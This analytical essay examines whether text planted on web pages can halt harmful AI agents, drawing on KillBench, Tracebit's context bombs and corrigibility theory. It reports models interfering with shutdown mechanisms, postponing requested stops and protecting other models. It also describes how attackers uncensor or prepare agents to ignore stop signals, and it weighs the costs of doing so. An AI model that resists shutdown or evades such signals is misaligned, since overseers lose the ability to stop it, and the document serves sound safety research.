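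The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower-ranked scores together cannot outweigh a higher-ranked one. If the task is worth at most 10 points either way, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy his conditions in the simplest case. An agent that acts without approval then loses 86 points, because the first score falls from +1 to −1. It could gain at most 85 from truthfulness, side effects and the task combined, so it waits for approval.

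Nayebi also shows that when an agent makes a single decision, learning its scores slightly wrong or planning slightly badly raises the chance of a violation only in proportion to the error.

His result for many decisions in a row needs much stronger conditions. It uses a discount factor γ, the value of a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now. The smallest of three safety margins must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B bounds the total reward in one step. That margin is less than the fourth weight, α₄, and B is more than 4α₄, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1 and γ must be below 1/9. As stated, the guarantee therefore covers only agents that give very little weight to rewards beyond the next step, which excludes most agents that plan a long task.

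Nayebi also acknowledges that existing measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but that agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. A corrigible agent can also do harm if nobody tells it to stop, so his proof that people benefit assumes an overseer who shuts it down whenever carrying on would be worse.

Attackers can also change an agent after its designers have finished. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure could also decide whether any given program will ever finish, which is known to be impossible (the halting problem). Checking a limited number of steps remains feasible. Holtman's earlier safety layer, described in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), has a similar limit. It provably works in "non-hostile universes", but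 strong enough hostile forces could break it. Neither proof offers much help against a fraudster who can alter his own copy of a model.

### What language models do when told to stop

Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable of the thirteen models tested resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

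Ambiguous instructions seem to explain much of this. The models had instructions to finish the problems, but nothing clearly indicated that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2 per cent or less in two of the three models. In the third, Grok 4, resistance remained at 72 per cent and fell to 2 per cent only with a much stronger instruction. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by clarifying the request, even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

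These results are evidence against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument doesn't assume one. A model that interferes with a switch to finish its maths problems is treating survival as a means to an end, as he predicted. One set of maths problems with nothing serious at stake is not enough to establish whether clear instructions will continue to override that reasoning as agents take on longer tasks.

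*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, reported a larger test in October 2026. The researchers inserted a request to stop into a recording of an agent's work and asked a model for the next move. The model can check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. They ran 63,000 such tests on seven models, using programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and recordings of developers at work with coding agents (SWE-chat).

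The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on the programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on the developers' sessions. In a smaller set of runs where the models could not check the request, most models complied less often. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not follow.

| Model | Programming, with check | Programming, no check | Command line, with check | Command line, no check |
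|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

The difference suggests that much of the apparent resistance is doubt about who sent the request. Even with the check available, the models called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of their failures on the command-line tasks, but they had rarely used the check in those cases.

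In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt does not explain them all. These failures made up a little under 1 per cent of all tests there. Some models explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the request but postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted its work. About a fifth of the failures in these sessions were milder cases in which the model agreed to stop but chose the response for postponing, which the scoring rules treat as non-compliance.

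The test covers only goals that a model receives in its context. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model pursuing a goal acquired in training might resist more, and that an agent would count as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever asking it to stop. Other experiments need similar caution. Fortune (2026) described a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or avoiding harm to other agents, but behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is correct. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise notes that a model's choice to keep running in its test does not show that the model has a motive to survive.

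### Resisting for its own goal or working for its operator

An agent may carry on after a stop request because shutdown would defeat its own goal, or because its operator told it to continue. One way to tell these cases apart is to have the operator order it to stop. An obedient agent will stop, while one that puts its own goal first may not.

The theory deals mainly with agents that resist shutdown to pursue their own goals. Soares, Thornley and Nayebi all ask how to make an agent accept shutdown from the person who controls the button, and they assume this person should have that power. The fraudster's agent could meet all their requirements if he controlled the button. It would stop as soon as he told it to, and until then it would keep copying addresses.

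The off-switch game shows why such an agent has little reason to heed the university. If the fraudster is the human in the game, copying the addresses is worth whatever it is worth to him. The university's stop signal is on the page whether or not copying them serves him, so the agent can't learn from it what he wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch-off to a lightning strike. If the agent expects 7 points from acting, and deferring would get it halted half the time whatever the fraudster wants, deferring is worth 3.5 points, so it acts. The more faithfully an agent serves its operator, the less weight it gives to a stranger's request. KillBench's claim to measure corrigibility therefore holds only if a website's owner is entitled to stop the agent.

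The measured rates fit this distinction. When models could check the request, the worst one in *ShutdownMod* ignored its operator in fewer than 12 per cent of tests on any set of tasks. In KillBench, agents kept working despite even the best stop signal in more than half of the runs they had not already refused. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but most of the KillBench agents were probably not defending their own survival. They were doing a task their operator had given them, and text on a website did not persuade them to abandon it.

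## How far the halt depends on the agent's own safety training

Many agents stop when they read certain text, but why they stop is less clear. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, accepts that Tracebit's context bombs seem to work, but only "against agents that have guardrails". He expects more attackers to use models without guardrails as it becomes more common to run models on one's own computer. If he is right, the university's stop signal can halt the fraudster's agent only while the fraudster uses a model trained to refuse.

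One reader replied under Schneier's post that models without guardrails might be even easier to subvert with planted text. The two views lead to opposite predictions about uncensored models, and Lee and Park have tested two such models.

### Refusal, filtering and obedience

Text on a web page can stop an agent by making its model refuse or by triggering the provider's filter. Uncensoring a model is meant to remove its refusals, and a fraudster can avoid the filter by running the model on his own computer.

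The model may also stop because it follows the instruction in the text, as it would follow a request to translate a paragraph, without assessing whether the task is harmful. The fraudster cannot remove the model's ability to follow instructions, because an agent that ignored all instructions would be useless to him. He can only try to limit whose instructions it follows.

All three can look the same in the results. In KillBench, a language model reads each step of a run and decides whether the agent declined on grounds such as safety or law. Lee and Park had one person label 100 steps to check these decisions. The person and the model agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the count of halts is probably sound. But an agent that obeys an order to refuse may write the same sentence as an agent that refuses because of its training. To tell them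 apart, an experimenter has to change the model or the service it runs on and see which halts remain.

### Halts that may belong to the provider

Tracebit's results count refusals and filtering together. This matters most for the three Chinese models, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek 4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, which Tracebit used through Chinese providers. GLM gained administrator access in 64 per cent of runs without the text and 6 per cent with it. DeepSeek completed at least one attack in every run without the text and in 13 per cent of runs with it.

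All three are open-weight models. If the providers' filters caused most of these halts, an attacker could avoid most of them by running the same models on rented computers, without uncensoring the models. Tracebit did not test this. Repeating the experiment on a host without filters would show how much of the effect comes from the model.

Claude Opus 4.8 is different because Anthropic has not published its parameters, so an attacker normally has to use it through a company's service. Tracebit tested it under an exception that Anthropic grants for cybersecurity work, so Opus would attack the account, but it still stopped when it read about dangerous biology. Tracebit chose subjects like this and largely avoided hacking, because an agent that has broken in far enough to find the decoy has already shown that it will do that kind of work.

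A context bomb can work against an attacker who has persuaded a model to ignore its rules about hacking but not its other rules. An uncensored model may lack those other rules too, and a privately run copy has no provider filter. Schneier's objection therefore applies well to context bombs, which are designed to trigger guardrails. But some also contain an urgent instruction, which an uncensored model might obey.

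### What the uncensored models did

KillBench shows more clearly how much of the halting effect remains when a model no longer refuses. The table gives the average conditional halt rate for each type of agent, weighting every model equally.

| Agent | AutoGuard's text | Order | Legal notice | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (4 models) | 56.8% | 62.9% | 29.6% | 4.6% |
| Multimodal (4 models) | 70.0% | 70.7% | 36.7% | 3.9% |
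| Prepared (4 models) | 16.4% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Uncensored (1 model) | 39.5% | 36.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The uncensored agent ran on an altered version of Qwen3.5 35B and refused almost none of the 550 tasks on its own. The legal notice halted 0.16 per cent of its runs, or about one run. The order halted 36.35 per cent and AutoGuard's text 39.47 per cent. Lee and Park conclude that removing a model's refusals leaves its ability to follow instructions intact, so a text that gives a command can still stop it.

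The closest comparison for the uncensored model, which is based on Qwen3.5, is the default agent on Qwen3.6 35B, which has its safety training. The two commanding texts had halt rates about a fifth lower on the uncensored model. The legal notice halted 14 per cent of the default agent's runs but had almost no effect on the uncensored model. Most of the commanding texts' effect on Qwen models may therefore come from the models' tendency to follow instructions rather than from safety training. However, because the two agents used different Qwen versions, the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing safety training.

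Incomplete uncensoring could also explain the halts, but obedience explains them better. If some safety training had survived and the signals had triggered it, the agent would probably have refused a few tasks on its own and stopped at the legal notice more than once, but it did neither.

But how often the uncensored agent halted depended on the text. AutoGuard's text worked best in the three scenarios for which Lee and Park first developed it, halting 72 per cent of the runs that collected personal data, 77 per cent of those that wrote divisive comments and 54 per cent of those that looked for security flaws. In each of the other five scenarios it halted between 0 and 14 per cent of runs, for a total of 14 out of 250. The handwritten order was more consistent, halting between 16 and 66 per cent of runs in each of the eight scenarios.

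In the February version of their paper, Lee and Park describe AutoGuard's text as a conditional instruction that tells the agent to refuse certain kinds of task. An obedient agent with a different kind of task would carry on, which would explain the gap between the scenarios. The default agent on Qwen3.6 showed a similar gap with its safety training intact, so the weakness seems to come more from the wording of the text than from the uncensoring.

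The uncensored agent also stopped late more often than most agents, in 19 per cent of runs with the order and 14 per cent with AutoGuard's text. Including immediate halts, each text eventually stopped a little over half the runs. A late stop helps the university only if the agent has not yet copied the addresses.

### How much one model can prove

Lee and Park gave the uncensored agent each task once with each signal. With 550 runs, chance could move a rate near 40 per cent by about four points either way. The three-point difference between AutoGuard's text and the order could therefore be due to chance, but the much larger gap between both of them and the legal notice could not.

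More runs on the same model would not show how other uncensored models behave. People make them from different original models and by different methods, and even unaltered models behave very differently from one another. The default agent running on Gemma 4, which has its safety training, halted less often than the uncensored Qwen model, so the presence of guardrails is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will stop.

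Some of the evidence does favour Schneier. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of KillBench's tasks before it saw a signal, Grok and Qwen about one in twenty, and Gemma almost none. Among the default agents, GPT-5.2 was also the most likely to halt at each signal and Gemma the least likely. A comparison of four models that differ in many ways cannot establish the cause, but one would expect this pattern if safety training were partly responsible for the halts.

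In February, Lee and Park had already tested AutoGuard's text on a different uncensored model, an altered version of Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how often the model refused and how often it achieved its harmful goal.

| Task | Refused, no signal | Refused, AutoGuard | Succeeded, no signal | Succeeded, AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal data | 5% | 96% | 88% | 0% |
| Writing divisive comments | 6% | 72% | 86% | 23% |
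| Looking for security flaws | 2% | 100% | 99% | 0% |

With the signal, the altered Llama refused in 89 per cent of runs on average, compared with 81 per cent for the five models that had their safety training. Lee and Park apparently did not tune the signal's text on this Llama, so the result is some evidence that a signal can work on a model it was not tuned on.

The published Llama results cover only AutoGuard's text, not the order or the legal notice, so they do not separate the effect of a command from the effect of a reason. They also include every refusal, whereas KillBench counts only immediate halts.

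Together, results from the two models show that stop signals can work on agents without guardrails, but not that an order will stop most uncensored agents. KillBench's rate of about four in ten is the more cautious estimate.

### When the operator expects a stop signal

An operator can prepare an agent specifically to withstand stop signals. In KillBench, this had a much larger effect than uncensoring the model, which does not protect it against an order. Preparation cut the average conditional halt rate from 56.8 to 16.4 per cent for AutoGuard's text, and from 62.9 to 7.7 per cent for the order.

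AutoGuard's text halted prepared agents about twice as often as the handwritten order, so its search is more useful here than the overall averages suggest. Most of the advantage came from Grok, which halted in 32 per cent of runs with AutoGuard's text and 6 per cent with the order. The order did slightly better on GPT-5.2, and neither text halted Gemma in as many as 2 per cent of runs.

Preparation changed how GPT-5.2 responded to the page but did not make it more willing to do harm. The prepared agent still refused about 30 per cent of the tasks on its own, compared with about 25 per cent for the default agent. An agent can therefore keep its safety training and still ignore the university's text, a case that Schneier's division between agents with and without guardrails leaves out.

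The February experiments showed the same weakness. Preparing agents for AutoGuard's text in effect cancelled the defence. Prepared agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to collect personal data and 84 per cent of attempts to write divisive comments, compared with averages of 76 and 82 per cent for the five main models without any signal.

Another reader of Schneier's post predicted that context bombs would be short-lived, because attackers would notice that their agents had stopped, find the cause and adapt. Tracebit publishes its context bombs so that other defenders can use them, but this also makes it easier for attackers to study them and adapt. Tracebit accepts that attackers will respond and that the technique will not stop all of them.

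### What preparation costs the attacker

Lee and Park reply that preparation is expensive because an attacker doesn't know which pages contain a stop signal. In their test, each page cost 32 per cent more and took about three times as long with precautions. They call this a powerful economic deterrent.

The increase in cost looks too small for that. Suppose one attempt to collect addresses costs the fraudster one cent. Without a signal, he succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so each success costs about 1.3 cents. With a signal on the page and a prepared agent, an attempt costs 1.32 cents and succeeds 79 per cent of the time, so each success costs about 1.7 cents. If he does not prepare the agent, fewer than one attempt in fifty succeeds, so the extra third of a cent per success is well worth paying.

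The extra cost could stop a barely profitable scheme, such as one that harvests millions of addresses and earns almost nothing from each. It will not deter someone who expects thousands of dollars from a single deceptive email, and it will matter even less if models become cheaper to run.

The delay might be more useful. A spammer can offset it by running three agents at once, but someone attacking a single company is less able to do so. If preparation slowed the whole attack as much as it slowed the reading of web pages, the 14 minutes that Tracebit's strongest agents needed for a critical action would become about 43, giving a security team almost half an hour more to respond. Nobody has measured this in a cloud account, where an agent spends much of its time on work other than reading web pages.

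Lee and Park tried a second defence, aimed at prepared agents. It reduced success at collecting personal data from 79 to 8 per cent, but only 35 per cent of those runs ended in a refusal, so in many of them the agent failed without halting. Success at writing divisive comments rose to 97 per cent, although the comments were no longer related to the article on the page. The defence could protect a list of addresses, but it does not work as a kill switch because it does not reliably halt the agent.

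KillBench includes no agent that is both uncensored and prepared for a stop signal. A determined attacker could easily build one, and it is probably the kind of agent a stop signal is least likely to halt. The 39 per cent figure for the uncensored agent therefore does not show what would happen if its operator expected the signal.

### How easily attackers can get an uncensored model

Uncensored models are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face in English, Chinese and Japanese and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidate repositories (project pages where people post files). It identified 12,360 connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on cheaper computers. On GitHub, where programmers share software, it also found 1,643 applications that included or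 recommended an uncensored model.

The figures show that the fraudster could get an uncensored model today, but not how many fraudsters have done so. One model can have dozens of copies, and many may go unused. Download counts would not measure use reliably either. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, points out that automated systems inflate these counts, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of people counts only once.

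Open-weight models are also capable. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that November, the best ones were less than a year behind the best closed models, and the gap had been shrinking. The update also reports that people had altered many open-weight models to remove safeguards or carry out harmful tasks, and that methods for preventing this remained immature. Filtering dangerous subjects out of training data looked more promising, but it cannot help with models that people have already downloaded.

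Removing the safeguards from Lee and Park's Llama model does not seem to have made it less capable. Without a stop signal, it achieved its harmful goal in 91 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent for the five models with safety training, presumably because it refused less often. Those tasks were fairly simple, but breaking into a cloud account is harder, and Tracebit has not yet measured how well uncensored models do it.

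Not all attackers have moved to such models. Tracebit cites a June 2026 Anthropic report of attackers using the company's models through Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic trains its models to refuse and runs its own filters, so those attackers' agents were subject to safeguards that a context bomb could trigger. Attackers who use a commercial model don't have to run their own, and the commercial model may be more capable. This is a reason to doubt that Schneier's forecast will come true quickly, but not a reason to think it is wrong.

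It is harder to predict whether a stop signal would halt agents in a developer's own tests. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A developer testing what a model can do has reason to relax the model's safeguards, much as Anthropic granted Tracebit an exception for Opus. Halt rates measured on a model's public version may then be a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it escaped from such a test.

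### Relying on somebody else's training

The university can choose the words of its stop signal, but it would still depend on how the model's maker decides the model should respond, what the provider decides its filter should block, and which model the fraudster chooses.

Any of these can change without the university hearing about it. In June, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a new classifier in less than three weeks. That classifier caused false alarms, which customers dislike, so a provider has good reason to make its filters more precise. A more precise filter might distinguish an agent that finds a paragraph about biology in a password store from one that asks for help with biology, and let the session continue. This would benefit ordinary users, but a context bomb that worked the week before would fail.

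Agents may not keep obeying, either. If companies get better at training their models to ignore instructions in web pages, an order from the university will have less effect, whether or not the task is harmful.

Defenders can respond by repeating AutoGuard's search, and Tracebit says it will update its published texts as it tests more of them. A security firm can keep doing this, but a university that pasted a paragraph into its staff page two years ago probably will not. The university also can't tell from its logs whether its text still works, because they don't show whether an agent left the page because it halted or because it had finished copying.

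Stop signals may also become less effective as they spread, because more attackers will have a reason to prepare their agents. Based on KillBench's averages for AutoGuard's text, the signal would halt about 53 per cent of runs if one attacker in ten used a prepared agent and the rest used default ones, but about 20 per cent if nine in ten used prepared agents. The attackers with the most to gain are the most likely to prepare, so the runs that continue may also be the most harmful.

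## Whether a stop signal can halt harmful agents and spare useful ones

A fraudster has a reason to prepare his agent for stop signals, but it doesn't occur to the conference organiser that anyone would want to stop an agent that is copying names for a list of speakers. Her agent therefore reaches the university's staff page with no protection against whatever text is there. If it halts, she doesn't get her list, and the university hasn't protected anyone.

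A stop signal is selective if it halts harmful agents much more often than benign ones. Otherwise, it is a clumsy way to ban automated visitors. If a server refuses her agent's requests, the organiser loses access to one page and the agent can look for the names elsewhere, but an agent that obeys a stop signal abandons the whole task.

Some site owners want to ban all agents. The legal notice in KillBench reserves the site for people, so an owner who means it would not consider it a mistake to stop a benign agent. But the university publishes its staff page so that people can find its linguists, and many of those people may now use an agent to search for them.

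### What happened to 250 legitimate tasks

Lee and Park gave an agent running on GPT-5.2 a set of 250 benign tasks, once without a signal and once with each of KillBench's four signals. To weigh the damage against the benefit, they calculate a cost per kill. This is the fall in completed benign tasks, in percentage points, divided by the percentage of harmful runs that the signal halted immediately. For AutoGuard's text it is:

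(78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 = 1.13

The 49.96 per cent is the average for three agents on GPT-5.2. The default agent halted in 62.75 per cent of all harmful runs, the prepared agent in 12.93 per cent and the multimodal agent in 74.20 per cent. The figures for all four signals in the table use the same formula.

| Signal | Benign tasks completed | Harmful runs halted | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
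| None | 78.66% | – | – |
| AutoGuard's text | 22.00% | 49.96% | 1.13 |
| Order | 0.80% | 52.90% | 1.47 |
| Legal notice | 1.60% | 31.88% | 2.42 |
| Optimised string | 48.39% | 6.11% | 4.95 |

The order and the legal notice stopped nearly all useful work, while AutoGuard's text stopped less of it. This is a better argument for the automated search than its halt rate, because the order halted slightly more of GPT-5.2's harmful runs. But the search did not reward sparing benign agents, so another search might not reproduce this advantage.

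GPT-5.2 failed about a fifth of the benign tasks even without a signal. Of the tasks it could otherwise complete, it failed 72 per cent with AutoGuard's text, 98 per cent with the legal notice and 99 per cent with the order. The conditional halt rates for the default agent on the same model were 83, 73 and 97 per cent respectively. By this comparison, the order stops harmful and harmless work at nearly the same rate, and the legal notice stops useful agents more often than harmful ones.

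The comparison is slightly biased against the signals, because a benign task counts as lost whatever the reason, while a harmful run counts as halted only if the agent refuses promptly. The optimised string halted about 6 per cent of harmful runs but cut the completion rate for benign tasks by 30 percentage points, perhaps because the gibberish distracted the agent without making it refuse. Some of the damage from AutoGuard's text may have the same cause, but the organiser would lose those tasks either way.

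Unsurprisingly, the three readable signals stop benign agents, since their wording applies to any agent, whatever its task. AutoGuard's text even states that a harmless purpose makes no difference. Harmful requests may also make an agent less responsive to such a text, since some of those in KillBench tell the model that its usual restrictions do not apply. The organiser's request contains no such statement, so her agent has less reason to dismiss the notice.

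The cost per kill also counts some halts that would have happened without a signal. In runs with no signal, GPT-5.2 refused about 62 per cent of the harmful tasks. In runs with a signal, it refused only about a quarter before reading the signal. Some of the later refusals would probably have happened anyway, and if so, the cost per additional halt was higher than 1.13.

Lee and Park ran the benign tasks on only one model, the one that most readily obeyed the order and the legal notice as a default agent. Benign agents on Gemma might lose far fewer tasks, but harmful agents on Gemma also mostly continued despite the stop signals.

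### When most visitors are harmless

The figure of 1.13, which is close to an even trade-off, compares equal numbers of harmful and benign runs. A real website is unlikely to get equal numbers of each, so the trade-off there may be different.

Suppose agents make 10,000 visits to a site and 1 per cent of them are harmful. At the rates for AutoGuard's text, the signal halts about 50 of the 100 harmful visits (100 × 0.4996). On the 9,900 legitimate visits, about 5,600 tasks fail that would otherwise have succeeded (9,900 × 0.5666), or 112 for each halt. If 10 per cent of visits are harmful, about ten legitimate tasks still fail for each halt. The signal halts as many harmful visits as it loses legitimate tasks only when about 53 per cent of visits are harmful, which is probably true of few public pages.

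This calculation applies benchmark rates to real traffic, where the tasks, models and wording will differ. It also assumes that 1 per cent of agents are harmful, and the share might be much higher on a site under attack. But the result does not depend much on the exact benchmark rates. At 1 per cent, even a signal that halted every harmful agent would have to stop fewer than about one in a hundred legitimate tasks to avoid stopping more legitimate tasks than harmful agents. At AutoGuard's halt rate, the limit is about one in two hundred.

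Filters that protect agents from prompt injection show how hard it is to reach such a low rate. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its complete defence unnecessarily checked or filtered 5.7 per cent of legitimate retrievals. Most of these contained language that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands. A stop signal with that loss rate would be much better than AutoGuard's text, but in the example above it would still lose about 11 legitimate tasks per halt.

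Such filters can also halt useful agents. *WARD* (2026), which proposes a filter for web agents, notes that many existing ones flag harmless tutorials and support pages because the text resembles instructions. A stop signal resembles instructions even more closely. *FocusAgent* (2025) describes an earlier defence in which a language model looks for injected text and ends the agent's task if it finds any. If the organiser's agent used this defence, the university's signal could end her task even though the agent would have ignored the signal. The fraudster would not install a filter that ends his own runs.

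If only 60 per cent of agents receive the signal, and harmful and benign agents are equally likely to miss it, both the halts and the losses fall by 40 per cent, so 112 benign tasks are still lost for each harmful run stopped. If the harmful agents are as well prepared as those in KillBench and the benign ones are not, only about 13 of the 100 harmful runs stop, and the ratio rises to about 430 to one.

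Whether a stop signal is worth using depends on the value of the tasks it stops, as well as their number. A hospital might reasonably accept 112 failed enquiries to stop one theft of patient records. That many failures seems far too many to protect a list of email addresses that anyone can copy by hand. The university may disagree, however, because it chooses the signal, which mostly disrupts other people's agents.

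Stopping a useful agent also affects some people more than others. The organiser can open the staff page herself and copy the names in an hour. Someone who uses an agent because she finds websites hard to operate may not have that option. The signal may also reach people who don't use an agent. KillBench counts a signal as delivered when it appears in the accessibility tree, which screen readers also use. A blind visitor's screen reader could therefore read out a long series of orders to refuse all tasks, or a warning of legal action, that sighted visitors never see.

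### A gentler wording

The February version of Lee and Park's paper reports an earlier test on benign agents, in which they put AutoGuard's texts into the websites of WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 13.1 per cent, the benchmark's official baseline, to 4.4 per cent. This drop of about two-thirds is close to the 72 per cent drop in KillBench, despite the different model and tasks.

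They then had a language model rewrite the texts with an explicit instruction not to block benign agents. The new wording caused no significant loss on WebArena, but refusals of harmful tasks fell by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lee and Park conclude that stopping harmful agents inherently conflicts with sparing benign ones, and that a defender should prioritize stopping the harmful ones.

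The figures seem to me to favour the gentler text.

Suppose the milder text stops 15 fewer of 100 harmful visits than the harsher text does. At GPT-4o's rates, it would save about 860 of 9,900 legitimate tasks, or 57 for each additional harmful visit it fails to stop. An agent that completes most of its tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, would have more to lose from the harsher text.

The evidence for the gentler wording is weak, though. A small loss is hard to detect in an agent that fails 87 per cent of its tasks anyway, and even a loss of one task in fifty would matter where nearly all visitors are harmless. Lee and Park also compared the harsher text with a published baseline, so differences between the two set-ups may explain part of the original fall.

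The lost refusals also point to a risk in exempting benign work. The model has to decide whether its task is benign, and a fraudster can give it a reason to think so by calling his list a research directory.

### Sensitive pages

Lee and Park propose that site owners put the signal only on sensitive pages, such as member directories and administration panels, and leave the rest of the site open to legitimate agents. They have not tested this. KillBench puts the signal on the second page an agent opens, whatever that page contains.

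The idea is sound where harmful and legitimate agents visit different pages. Suppose all 100 harmful visits in the earlier example include the administration panel, which only five legitimate agents open. A signal there would halt about 50 harmful runs and about three legitimate tasks.

Putting the signal in the staff directory is less promising. If 900 legitimate agents open the directory along with the 100 harmful ones, the number of legitimate tasks lost per harmful agent halted falls from 112 to about ten. That is a large improvement, and agents that only look up term dates or a campus map can work undisturbed. But the 900 include a conference organiser's agent, which is collecting the same addresses as the fraudster's. Moving the signal to the administration panel would spare both agents, since the fraudster's has no reason to go there either.

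### Decoys

A decoy avoids this difficulty because it contains nothing that a legitimate visitor needs. Tracebit argues that an attacking agent is likely to list and read every password in a cloud account, whereas an agent fixing a fault will read the one it needs. If 90 per cent of harmful agents and 1 per cent of benign ones opened a decoy, a text with AutoGuard's rates would stop about 1.2 legitimate tasks for each harmful agent it halted in the example with 10,000 visits, instead of 112. If only 0.1 per cent of benign agents opened it, the text would stop about one legitimate task for every eight harmful agents halted.

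Those percentages are assumptions, and Tracebit has published no data to replace them. The agents in its main test were all attackers, and it reports no test of how often benign agents would open a decoy. A benign agent that opens one would probably stop too, because Tracebit chose the texts by giving agents routine maintenance tasks that led them to each candidate, then keeping the candidates that worked best. Some benign work, such as taking an inventory of a company's passwords or auditing its security, involves opening everything.

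Tracebit also suggests choosing texts that affect only certain providers' models. A company whose own agents run on Claude could plant a text on Chinese political subjects, which would target Chinese models and should not affect Claude. This could let the company's agents keep working, but it would leave the account open to an attacker using Claude, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the most capable attacker in Tracebit's test. A public website cannot use this method to separate harmful agents from useful ones, because either kind may run on any model.

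Mistakes are easier to correct in a company's own account, because staff can learn from the canary's alert that one of their agents has stopped, then restart it and keep it away from the decoy. The university has no way to tell the organiser why her agent came back without a list.

### Signals that depend on the task

Lee and Park also propose signals that apply only to certain tasks. The university could tell agents to stop only if they are collecting contact details in bulk, so that agents looking up one person's office hours could continue. Lee and Park have not tested this as a remedy in KillBench. It would work only if the model applied the condition correctly, and the February results give some reason for caution. They described AutoGuard's texts then as conditional instructions, but GPT-4o still succeeded on two-thirds fewer ordinary tasks when the texts were present.

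A narrow condition also protects against fewer kinds of harm. A text about contact details is unlikely to stop an agent that writes abusive comments. As a site owner adds conditions to cover every kind of harm, the text will stop more legitimate work.

Another untested proposal is to include benign agents in AutoGuard's search, so that a candidate text loses points when it stops useful work. The search could test equal numbers of harmful and benign runs, adding a point for each harmful run halted and subtracting one for each benign task lost. The present results suggest that all four of KillBench's signals would then score below zero on GPT-5.2, which is worse than a blank page. The search might still find a better text, since nobody has yet looked for one with this scoring.

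Even a much better text could not easily stop the fraudster's agent while sparing the organiser's, because both are collecting contact details in bulk from the same page. The model can tell them apart only by what their operators have told it, and the fraudster can copy the organiser's request word for word.

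## Whether an agent should obey a stop signal from a web page

Even if a stop signal spared every useful agent, it would work only on agents that follow commands in a stranger's text, which developers train them not to do. The conference organiser wants her agent to ignore such commands, because if she lets it read her email, hidden text in a message could make it forward her correspondence. The university, however, needs the command in its footer to stop the fraudster's agent. Both agents may run on the same model, in which case the training that protects the organiser also helps the fraudster's agent ignore the university's command.

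### Better resistance, weaker orders

Suppose a model follows half of the instructions planted in web pages, whatever their content, and its developer then trains it to follow only 1 per cent. Hijackings and halts caused by orders on a page both fall by 98 per cent. The developer will gladly accept this because its customer is the organiser rather than the university.

Models may be more willing to obey an order to stop than other orders. Stopping by mistake usually only wastes some time, whereas sending money by mistake may do permanent damage. This willingness could partly explain why KillBench's order worked much more often than the planted instructions Khodayari and colleagues tested, although the texts, tasks and models also differed.

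*ShutdownMod*, a more recent test by Biyani and colleagues, suggests that leading models are still fairly willing to stop for senders they cannot verify. On the command-line tasks, Fable 5 stopped for 77 per cent of requests from such senders. Five of the other six models stopped for more than 70 per cent, and Qwen 3.8 for about half. But these requests appeared in recordings of computer work, and a model may be more likely to act on text there than on a sentence in a website's footer.

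KillBench's prepared agents ignored most stop signals, which gives a rough idea of how stronger resistance would affect such signals. But their operator expected the signals, so their halt rates do not predict the effect of general training against prompt injection. Lee and colleagues accept that a kill switch must work despite the defences developers add to agents, but they have not tested their signals against those defences.

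A developer could train a model to ignore all of a page's commands except commands to stop, but anyone who can write on a page could then exploit that exception. A shopkeeper could put a stop command in a review of a rival's vacuum cleaner, which would halt any shopping agent trained this way before it reached the price. The agent would still be safe from theft, but its operator could not rely on it to finish its tasks.

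### Learning from a page without obeying it

A model can use the information on a web page without following the page's instructions. An agent that books train tickets has to rely on the timetable, but it need not obey the advertisement next to it. Similarly, if a university states in its footer that its staff have not agreed to let anyone collect their addresses, an agent that resists instructions from web pages can still take that fact into account, as it would a train cancellation.

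The university shows the statement to every visitor, so the agent learns nothing from it about whether its operator is a fraudster. If the chance was one in a hundred before the agent read the statement, it is still one in a hundred. The agent does learn that the staff object. That is relevant to the organiser's task as well as the fraudster's, because both want the same addresses.

A sensible agent might then list the names and fields, leave out the addresses and tell its operator why. The organiser would get most of what she wanted and could ask the department to pass on her invitations. The fraudster would get no addresses. KillBench would probably record both runs as failures to halt.

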